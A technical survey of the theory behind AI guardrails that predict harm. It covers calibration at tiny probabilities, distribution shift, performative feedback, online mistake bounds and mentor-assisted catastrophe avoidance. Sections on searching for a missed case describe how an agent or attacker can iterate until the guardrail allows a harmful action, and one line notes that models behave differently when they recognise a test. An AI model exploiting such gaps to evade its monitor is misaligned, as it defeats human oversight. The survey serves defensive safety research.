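The right probability threshold for blocking an action depends on the costs. If blocking the action costs $1 and the harm would cost $10,000, the action is worth blocking when the probability of harm is above 1 in 10,000. If the harm would cost $1 million, the threshold should be 1 in 1 million. Developers often don't know these costs when they train the model, and the best model for one set of costs may be a poor one for another.

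*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) defines an omnipredictor relative to a family of loss functions and a class of decision rules. For any loss in the family, a simple adjustment of the predictor's output, such as a new threshold, gives an average loss almost as low as that of the best rule in the class, without any new data. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that don't change too steeply, including fixed penalties for misses and false alarms. Omniprediction alone takes less data than multicalibration. According to Okoroafor, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε³, where ε is the allowed error.

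This would suit an operator who buys an opaque harm predictor and sets the thresholds later. But if every rule in the comparison class fails to predict a type of harm, the omnipredictor may fail to predict it too. The gap allowed by "almost as low" also scales with the losses. If the gap is $0.001 when the worst loss is $1, it could be $1,000 per action when the worst loss is $1 million.

### The probability of a single event

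All these guarantees concern groups of actions, but a guardrail has to decide about a single action. Suppose an agent is about to delete an old log file from a customer's server. Suppose also that deleting log files does harm once in 100,000 times, while commands on this customer's server do harm once in 50. The deletion belongs to both groups, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would allow it based on the first rate and block it based on the second. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class.

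Narrowing the group to log deletions on this server seems sensible, but narrowing it further eventually leaves only the action itself, which happens once and either does harm or doesn't. Dwork and colleagues note that outcomes alone can't show whether any true probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Every outcome may be determined in advance by a pattern too complex for anyone to compute.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Lily Hu, 2024) uses the reference class problem to criticise the common claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone who receives it. Calibration within one set of groups doesn't show that those groups are the right ones for judging an individual. We also can't require calibration in every group, because any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated on the group made up of exactly the cases it gets wrong.

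*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because probabilities come from models and there is no unique true probability for a reference class to reveal. Even on this view, the operator still has to choose a model.

Data can help with the choice between models. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that nobody can measure an individual probability, but a model is wrong if its average prediction for a large group doesn't match the group's average outcome. Suppose one model gives probabilities at least 5 percentage points higher than another on some large set of actions. Their averages on that set differ by at least 5 points, so enough outcomes will refute at least one of the models. Disagreements can persist if they are small or concern few actions. For a rare action, one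 model might give 2% and the other one in a million, with no prospect of enough data to refute either.

### Measured calibration

Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none in any of them.

Yibo Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested models on the harm predictor's task, using about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident in their verdicts, with ECEs from 13 to 37%. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B both had ECEs of about 13%, but Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% of harmful items while OLMo-2-7B missed 54%. Dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average, though one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half the harmful items. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) likewise finds that Qwen3Guard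 and WildGuard are among the most accurate guard models but have less reliable confidence, and that Qwen3Guard makes many of its errors with over 90% confidence.

Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, seems to cause much of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that models' next-token probabilities are generally well calibrated before post-training and much less so after it. One explanation is that pretraining minimises the logarithmic score, which is lowest on average when the probabilities are accurate. A reward for correct answers does not favour lower confidence when an answer is likely to be wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with such rewards makes models more overconfident on mathematics problems.

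The damage that reinforcement learning does to calibration is reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restores calibration with a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models trained with a reward based on the Brier score were well calibrated, while those rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident.

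A simpler repair is temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by one constant. It cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 in Hu's tests. It didn't change any verdicts, because the cut-off was 50% and dividing log-odds never moves a prediction across 50%. It would change many verdicts with a 1% threshold. The best constant for Llama-3.1-8B was 9, which turns a raw prediction of 1% into 37%. The raw probability would have to be about 10⁻¹⁸ for the corrected one to be 1%.

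Evidence that multicalibration corrections help is mixed. According to *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), Hansen and colleagues found in 2024 that the corrections have limited effect on tabular data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes benchmarks on which an ordinary calibration method gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a correction. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), the correction made no difference to one image classifier whose ECE was already 1%, and temperature scaling made it slightly worse.

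One reason may be that each correction lowers the squared error, so a large network trained to minimise that error may have few corrections left to make. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea. It is less reassuring for rare harms, because correcting the predictions for payments to new accounts would lower the average squared error by less than one millionth, and training could easily fail to make such a small improvement.

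### Probabilities near zero

Most of this evidence concerns predictions far above the thresholds that a guardrail needs. An ECE calculated with ten equal bins can't distinguish a prediction of 1% from a prediction of one in a million, because both fall in the same bin. Even a separate bin for the lowest predictions would need a great deal of data. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate of at most one in a million takes three days of fully labelled traffic without any harm. For a harm as serious as a poisoned reservoir, the threshold might be one in a billion, which would take about eight years to confirm.

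*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) studies a related repair, which recalibrates forecasts of how severe an outcome will be once it passes a threshold. The repair's reliability depends on the number of past outcomes above the threshold, not the size of the whole data set. When there were very few such outcomes, the repair sometimes improved calibration but made forecasts of extreme outcomes worse. The experiments don't establish a number that is always safe.

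Developers can avoid collecting such data by fitting a curve to more common cases and extending it towards zero. Temperature scaling does this implicitly. Hu fitted each constant on about 700 items, half of them harmful, and the fitted curve gives a corrected probability for every raw score, including scores that would correspond to a one-in-a-million chance of harm. A data set of that size is too small to show whether corrected probabilities that low are right.

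## When the cases met in use differ from the training data

Nearly every guarantee so far holds only for the distribution that supplied the labelled cases. If a company tests its guardrail on payments made in March and criminals change their methods in April, the bound still holds for payments like those in March, but it no longer limits the guardrail's current errors. This difference between the cases used in training or testing and those met in use is called a distribution shift. Adaptive conformal methods tolerate any shift, but they tighten the threshold only after a miss. To limit errors in advance, we have to assume something about how the new cases relate to the old ones.

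### How far an error rate can grow

The easiest assumption to work with is a limit on how much more common any kind of case can become. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in testing and Q(x) its probability in use, and suppose that Q(x) is at most C times P(x) for every x. If the right answer for each case stays the same, then

error in use = Σ Q(x) ≤ C · Σ P(x) = C · error in testing,

where both sums run over the cases that the model gets wrong. At a C of 100, an error rate of 0.1% can become 10%. This happens when the cases that become 100 times as common include all the ones the model gets wrong. That would be an unlucky coincidence if the shift had nothing to do with the model, but it is quite likely if somebody is looking for the model's mistakes.

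The same calculation applies to the miss rate, with P and Q as distributions over harmful cases. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% in use when C is 100, a tester has to show a miss rate of at most 0.01% in testing. That takes about 30,000 harmful cases without a miss, compared with 299 if the distribution doesn't shift.

For a kind of case that never occurs in the test distribution, P(x) is zero and no value of C is large enough. Suppose 5% of next year's harmful actions use a technique that nobody has yet recorded. A predictor that misses 0.1% of the others could then miss just over 5% of all harmful actions. More tests on the old techniques would not lower this figure, and nobody can measure the 5% in advance.

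### Models that pass the same test

A network's behaviour on kinds of cases it has not been tested on can depend on chance events in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. On held-out images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original images did not clearly predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

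The paper calls this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. One example is a standard epidemic model with one parameter for how fast the disease spreads and another for how long people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which depends on both. For instance, a growth rate of 0.2 a day fits a disease that keeps people infectious for 5 days and a slower-spreading one that keeps them infectious for 20. A held-out test on early data can't distinguish these two versions, but by the model's equations, 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the 5-day version and 48% in the 20-day version.

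Calibration has the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. Starting from a larger pretrained model didn't remove the problem. Such a model was much more accurate on corrupted images, but for some kinds of corruption its copies still varied over ten times as much as on ordinary images.

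Disagreement between retrained copies can be a warning sign of errors, even without labels. When two copies disagree about a case, at most one of them is right, so their average error is at least half the rate at which they disagree. Pairs of copies in the 50-network experiment disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. This implies an average error of at least 25% on ObjectNet. The actual average error was 74%, because both copies were often wrong at once. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

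Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, even on familiar kinds of case.

### What unlabelled cases can show

Developers can compare the unlabelled cases that a guardrail collects in use with the training data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound for this situation. For every model h in a hypothesis class H,

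err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ div(P, Q) + λ.

- err_Q(h) is the model's error in use.
- err_P(h) is its error on the training distribution, which a held-out test can measure.
- div(P, Q) is the divergence. For any two models in H, we can compare how often they disagree under P with how often they disagree under Q. The divergence is twice the largest such gap.
- λ is the lowest total that any single model in H achieves when we add its error under P to its error under Q.

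The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves λ. The error of h in use is at most the error of h* in use plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate under P by at most ½ div(P, Q), and their disagreement rate under P is at most the sum of their errors under P. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Estimating the divergence requires no labels, because it depends only on how often models disagree. With m unlabelled cases from each distribution and a class of VC dimension d, the estimate adds a margin of

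4 √( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

Even for simple cut-offs, which have a VC dimension of 1, a million cases from each distribution leave a margin of 2.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, the margin is 230 times the rate of harm. The estimate is useless for a large neural network, because a class that can fit random labels can separate any two samples perfectly. The estimated divergence then takes its maximum value and the bound exceeds 100%, even if the two distributions are identical.

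λ is harder still, because it includes an error rate in use and nobody can estimate that without labels from use. Suppose a clinic learns from adults that doses of 10 mg or more are harmful, and then applies this cut-off to children, for whom the true limit is 5 mg. Both groups receive the same range of doses, with 20% of them between 5 and 10 mg. The error on adults is zero, and so is the divergence, because the doses alone look the same. But any single cut-off between 5 and 10 mg is wrong on a total of 20% across the two groups, so λ is 20%. The adult cut-off is wrong on exactly 20% of the children's doses, and only the children's outcomes can reveal this.

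*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the distance between the true labelling rules in training and in use, partly because λ is usually intractable to compute. Measuring that distance, like computing λ, requires labels for cases met in use.

### Why a cleverer algorithm doesn't help

A companion paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), considers learners that receive labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. Many methods for such learners assume covariate shift, which means that the mix of cases changes but the chance of harm for each exact case does not. The paper proves that even under covariate shift, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed when only the divergence is small or only λ is small.

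A small divergence is not enough. Suppose every dose in the training data is an odd number of milligrams and safe, while every dose in use is even and harmful. Covariate shift holds, because no dose has two different labels. The divergence is tiny, because cut-offs can barely separate odd numbers from even ones. But a learner that has seen only safe doses will wrongly label nearly every dose in use as safe.

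No other learner can reliably do better, because the data are also consistent with a world where the even doses are all safe. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, and the error rates of any rule it returns add up to 100% across the two. So in at least one of them, the learner has at least a 50% chance of returning a rule that is wrong on at least half the cases.

Covariate shift is a plausible but weak assumption for a harm predictor. The consequences of a fully described action shouldn't depend on when somebody takes it, but such actions almost never recur, so the assumption hardly limits what can happen with new ones.

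The same paper examines reweighting, a common repair that gives more weight to the training cases that most resemble those in use. It constructs two tasks in which the learner's data look the same. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, add that even under strong assumptions, including realizability, the number of cases a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows, though most of the cases it needs can be unlabelled.

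### Learners that can abstain

All these results concern learners that have to answer every case. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the learner abstain and obtain a guarantee for any P and any Q. In their framework, called PQ learning, the learner returns a model and a set of cases on which to use it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(share of P on which it abstains) + (share of Q that it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

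Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs a batch of unlabelled cases from use:

1. Train a model h on the labelled data.
2. Look for a rival model in the class that agrees with h on the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Abstain wherever h and the rival disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rival is left.

This works because the true rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training cases. If h were still wrong on many of the cases it answers, the true rule would be a rival, and the algorithm would not have stopped. In a small experiment, a related algorithm was trained only on lower-case letters and then given a mix of lower-case and capital letters. It abstained mostly on the capitals and was highly accurate on the rest.

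The batch also helps against an attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it. A learner that fixes its rules in advance will get every copy wrong, but in a batch the copies form a suspicious cluster. The attacker still succeeds if a single copy does the damage before anyone examines the batch.

The guarantee limits abstentions on P but not on Q, so if every action in use is of a new kind, the learner may send all of them to reviewers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs roughly d/(εr) labelled cases, where r is the allowed rate of abstention on P and ε is the allowed error in use. In the running example, missing at most 1% of harm requires ε to be one in a million. If r is 1%, which already means 10,000 reviews a day, a class of VC dimension 1 needs about 100 million labelled actions, or 100 days of traffic. A class with a VC dimension of a billion needs about 270 million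 years of traffic.

The theorem also assumes that the true rule is in the class and does not change. If the best model in the class is wrong on a share η of cases both in training and in use, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and abstentions below roughly √η. If η is 1 in 10,000, this limit is about 1%, which is 100 times the rate of harm in the running example. Rejectron must also find the model in the class with the fewest errors on any given data set, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes.

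### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. Their learner sees labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled cases from use, then either rejects the entire batch or accepts it and returns a model. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

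- Soundness: if it accepts, the model's error in use is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the unlabelled cases in use have the same distribution as those in training, it accepts.

The completeness condition rules out a learner that rejects everything, but it allows a learner to reject after a harmless shift.

The main method computes the average of each input feature in the training data and in the batch of cases met in use, then the averages of products of two features, three features and so on up to some limit. It rejects the batch if any of these averages differ noticeably between the two sets, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training data. The method is sound if two low-degree polynomials enclose the true rule, one always above it and one always below, with a small average squared gap between them in training. If the averages match, the gap is also small in use.

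Later work covers more kinds of model. In the table, N is the number of input features, and the running times for single cases hold when the allowed rates of error and abstention are fixed.

| Source | Unit rejected | Models covered | Training distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and colleagues (2023) | Batch | Linear cut-offs | Gaussian | N^O(log 1/ε) |
| Klivans and colleagues (2023) | Batch | Decision trees of size s | Uniform over yes/no features | N^O(log(s/ε)) |
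| Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* | Batch | Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded and well-behaved | Polynomial in N and 1/ε |
| Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* | Single case | Lists of s alternative conditions, each a combination of features | Uniform over yes/no features | N^O(log² s) |

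The 2025 paper on neural networks also covers deeper networks, but the running time then grows extremely fast. For a network of depth t with k neurons in the first hidden layer, the running time includes a factor of 2 to the power of roughly k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε. With 10 neurons, a depth of 3 and an ε of 0.1, the exponent is over 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner also fits polynomials, so its certificate applies to the model it produces, not to a network a developer has already trained.

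Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. One natural class for harm prediction is the set of rules under which adding a risk factor never makes an action safer. The 2023 paper proves that certifying this class takes time exponential in the number of risk factors, although ordinary learning without a shift is much faster. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the training distribution can be anything, rejecting batches is as hard as rejecting single cases. In that setting, an efficient method for linear cut-offs would also solve a long-standing open problem that most researchers believe is intractable. The 2026 paper avoids this obstacle for linear cut-offs by letting the learner request labels for cases it chooses before it sees any from use. A developer could do something similar by asking experts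 to judge invented actions.

None of these methods can detect a change in what is harmful if the actions look the same. The 2023 paper proves that an error on the order of λ is unavoidable, so the clinic's learner could accept the children's doses and still be wrong about 20% of them.

### Forecasts that change outcomes

A harm predictor can itself cause a distribution shift, because people act on its forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to a customer it considers risky, which makes the customer more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ).

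A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. The two can differ, as in a simple case based on one of the paper's examples. Suppose that a forecast of 0.5 + θ makes the event happen with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model has a θ of 0.25, so it forecasts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. The model with the lowest squared error forecasts 83%, although the event then happens only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the squared error by more than the miscalibration adds. A developer who chooses the harm predictor with the lowest loss in use could therefore choose one that makes harm more likely.

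Many developers respond to drifting data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is γ-strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere), its gradient changes at a rate of at most β, and

s < γ / β,

where s is the most that the distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining has no guarantee of convergence if any of these conditions fails. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters. Even convergence may not help, since *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. When s is between γ/(2β) and γ/β in that problem, retraining is guaranteed to converge to this worst model.

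Guardrails are especially awkward because they use thresholds. A tiny change in a predicted probability can switch an action from allowed to blocked, so the resulting distribution of cases can jump. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that there may then be no stable model. For example, suppose thieves can use either of two payment routes and the guardrail can block only one. When it blocks route A, the thieves move to B. Retraining on the new data makes it block B, and they move back to A.

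The same paper describes a recent result by Farina and Perdomo that does not require a smooth response. It uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Choosing at random among the models the algorithm produces is approximately stable, no matter how the data respond. In the example, blocking each route half the time is stable, but the guardrail still misses half the thefts.

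### Searching for a missed case

A shift can also come from an agent or attacker that keeps proposing actions until the guardrail allows one. Suppose the predictor misses each harmful action independently with probability 1 in 10,000, and the search tries 10,000 harmful candidates. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

With 30,000 harmful candidates, the chance that the predictor misses at least one is 95%. The miss rate on the candidates is still 1 in 10,000, but any harmful action that the search carries out is one that the predictor missed. Missed cases can therefore be up to 10,000 times as common among the harmful actions the search selects as they were in testing. This can happen without any intention to deceive the guardrail, since a planner that optimises against a learned model can similarly favour actions that the model misjudges.

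To keep the chance of a miss below 1% over 10,000 attempts, the predictor needs a miss rate of about one in a million, which would take 3 million harmful test cases to confirm. Limiting the number of attempts is much easier. If the guardrail hands control to a person after ten blocked actions, the chance that one of ten harmful attempts gets through is at most 0.1%. This bound holds even if the misses aren't independent, because the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

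The 63% figure depends heavily on the candidates being independent, however. If the 10,000 candidates are 100 plans with 100 trivial variations each, and all variations of a plan pass or fail together, the chance of finding a miss falls to about 1%. But if the search does find a miss, all 100 variations of that plan will work.

All these figures assume the predictor is as likely to miss each candidate as it was to miss a test case. An attacker who can see the predictor's scores can keep altering an action to lower its score. The miss rate measured in testing then places no limit on how often such actions get through.

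## Guarantees for sequences of decisions, and asking for help

Online learning theory doesn't assume a fixed distribution, so its guarantees can hold against an attacker who adapts to the guardrail. Cases arrive one at a time, and the learner answers each one before finding out the right answer. The guarantee has to hold for every sequence of cases, including one in which an adversary chooses each case after seeing the learner's earlier answers.

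### Mistake bounds and regret

Without a fixed distribution, a guarantee needs some other assumption. Otherwise, as Shalev-Shwartz (2011) explains in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, an adversary can wait for each answer and then declare the opposite correct. One such assumption is realizability, which here means that some rule in the hypothesis class gives the right answer every time. A mistake bound limits the total number of errors a learner can make on any realizable sequence.

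The halving algorithm has a simple mistake bound. It starts with N candidate predictors, one of them perfect, and repeats two steps:

1. Give the answer that most of the remaining candidates give.
2. After finding out the right answer, discard every candidate that was wrong.

Each time the algorithm errs, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, so M mistakes leave at most N/2ᴹ of them. The perfect candidate always remains, so N/2ᴹ is at least 1 and

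M ≤ log₂ N.

With a million candidates, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs. A learner that instead follows any one candidate that has been right so far could make 999,999 mistakes.

The bound is much weaker for a large network. If the candidates are all the settings of a billion 16-bit parameters, log₂ N is 16 billion, so the bound allows 16 billion mistakes. In the running example of a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, the guardrail could miss every harmful action for about 440,000 years without exceeding the bound. The algorithm is also impossible to run at this size, because it has to poll every setting.

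For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension replaces log₂ N. It is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. It can be infinite even for simple classes, such as the class of cut-offs above which a dose is harmful. The adversary keeps asking about the dose halfway between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be harmful. Both answers are consistent with the earlier ones, so the adversary can always choose the one the learner did not predict.

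Halving depends heavily on realizability. If no candidate is perfect, a few exceptions can eliminate the best one, and eventually all of them. Regret is a measure that avoids this assumption:

regret = the learner's errors − the errors of the best single candidate in hindsight.

Low regret is still impossible against an unrestricted adversary. Suppose one candidate always answers "safe" and another always answers "harmful". The adversary can make the learner wrong in all T rounds, while one of the two candidates is wrong in at most half of them. But if the learner chooses its answers partly at random, and the adversary has to fix each right answer before seeing the random choice, there is an algorithm with

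expected regret ≤ √( T ln N / 2 ).

The average regret per round shrinks towards zero. With a million candidates, the bound allows about 2,600 extra errors in the first million actions, although only 100 of those actions are harmful. The bound exceeds the total number of harmful actions for about the first 690 days.

### What "predicts well" should mean

In his blog essay *Online guarantees and AI control*, Paul Christiano proposes using guarantees of this kind to define good prediction. By this definition, a model predicts well if it does about as well as the best predictor in some comparison class, such as all the strategies a living human could carry out. He prefers this definition because it requires no assumption about where the data come from.

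The essay also shows how such a guarantee can fail to help. Suppose a model predicts some trivial detail much better than any human can. Each success puts it a point ahead of the best human strategy, so it can give completely wrong answers to important questions without falling behind overall. For instance, a harm predictor that beats human reviewers on 500 harmless but confusing actions a day could miss all 100 harmful ones and still have the better record.

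To fix this, Christiano proposes including in the comparison class every strategy that humans could carry out with the model's help. A person who relied on the model for trivial details but on ordinary judgment for important decisions would do better than the model described above, so that model would no longer count as a good predictor. Christiano calls this approach unsatisfying. It also still permits a small number of errors, and even one could be as serious as poisoning a reservoir.

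### Answering correctly or not at all

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, in which the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or abstain. One wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of abstentions must also stay below a limit fixed in advance.

The learner needs to find out the right answer only when it abstains. This suits a guardrail better than ordinary online learning does, because reviewers have to examine only the actions the guardrail sends them.

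If the class has a finite number N of candidates and the answers contain no noise, the learner can answer when all the remaining candidates agree and abstain otherwise. Each abstention eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner abstains at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron always starts a fight unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups but only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 379 times.

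Other simple classes are much harder. Suppose exactly one of 1,048,576 possible commands is harmful. A learner that always answers "safe" makes only one mistake, after which it knows the harmful command. But a KWIK learner has to abstain on every new command until the harmful one appears, which can take 1,048,575 abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use this class in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* to show how demanding KWIK learning is. A low mistake bound can also be misleading, since the one mistake here is allowing the only harmful command.

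Sayedi and colleagues show that tolerating k mistakes reduces the number of abstentions to at most

(k + 1) N^(1/(k+1)).

With a million candidates, allowing one mistake lowers the maximum number of abstentions from 999,999 to 2,000, and allowing two lowers it to 300. This is worthwhile when a mistake means a misdirected refund, but not when it means a disaster.

Predicting probabilities takes many abstentions even without an awkward class. The method of Li and colleagues abstains ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) times to estimate a single unknown probability to within ε. If δ is 5%, that is about 18,000 times when ε is 1%, and 1.8 trillion times when ε is one in a million.

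KWIK learning also assumes realizability. If the bar has two troublemakers, the learner may identify one and then confidently predict a quiet night when only the other is present. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) develops a version without this assumption.

### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, permit mistakes but require the total risk from them to vanish. In each round, an agent observes an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe on input x in round t, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs, and

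regret = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action).

A product is much less forgiving than an average, because small risks accumulate over many rounds, as they do in Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation.

Plaut and colleagues want the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to both approach zero as T grows. They assume that the agent never observes the payoffs and has to learn entirely from the mentor's actions, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

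To do this, it needs some way to apply an answer about one input to another. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. Writing m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, they require a constant L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

| μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

In other words, doing what the mentor would do in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one.

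Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If an algorithm asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk greatest in the middle. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests for help, and L is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the risky action in about 450,000 rounds. The average risk in each of those rounds is only 1 in 40,000,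 but the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive theorem excludes such arbitrary patterns. It shows that an agent can meet both goals if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online model. Its assumptions are:

- The algorithm knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. This is realizability again, applied to the mentor instead of the world.
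- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth". Smooth inputs come from distributions that never make any set of inputs more than a fixed number of times as likely as a uniform distribution would.
- The mentor follows one fixed policy and answers whenever the agent asks.
- Local generalization holds for some way of representing inputs as points in a space with n dimensions.
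- The agent can measure how far a new input is from earlier ones in that representation.
- There are finitely many actions, and the algorithm knows the number of rounds in advance.

The algorithm uses a standard low-regret method to learn to imitate the mentor, and asks for help at random times to keep learning. Before acting on its own, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action for a nearby input, and asks for help if not. The low-regret method limits how often the algorithm departs from the mentor's policy, and the check limits the risk each time it does.

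For T rounds and n dimensions, the regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million rounds and one dimension, the regret is at most 1% and the agent asks for help at most 100,000 times. With ten dimensions, the bounds rise to 52% and about 720,000 requests. Reducing the regret bound to 1% would then take 10⁴² rounds.

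The distance measure may be even harder to supply, because a harm predictor needs a representation that places nearly identical commands far apart if their effects differ. The theorem requires only that such a representation exists and that the agent can measure distances in it, but a developer would still have to find a reliable way to measure them.

### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't penalise the agent for getting into a worse situation than the mentor would have. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation. Its agent acts in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to a new state with some probability. There may be infinitely many states, some actions may be irreversible, and nobody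 resets the agent after a disaster.

They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which action leads where. Some earlier definitions of regret would assign no regret to an agent in Hell, since it can do nothing better from there. The 2025 paper instead compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when each is run separately from the same starting state.

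The paper's proof treats the probabilities of moving between states as payoffs in the catastrophe model, and shows that the agent's regret in total reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in that model. Regret in that model shrinks towards zero as T grows, so avoiding catastrophe is enough to make the average loss of reward per round shrink towards zero too. An agent with a fixed chance of ending up in Hell when the mentor would reach Heaven would lose reward at a steady rate, so the theorem rules this out for large T.

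The new theorem keeps the assumptions about the policy class. It also assumes that local generalization holds for the probabilities of moving between states, and that the agent observes the whole state. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They compare requiring exact distances to requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

### Doing better than the adviser

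*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies a similar problem with finitely many states and actions. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and an adviser's behaviour, and one of them must be true. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state its probability of taking an action that is best in the long run must exceed some minimum.

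An adviser can meet these conditions and still perform badly. For example, if no action can do lasting damage, an adviser who acts at random meets them. The agent still learns to perform almost as well as the best possible policy, whereas the agents of Plaut and colleagues are only meant to match their mentor.

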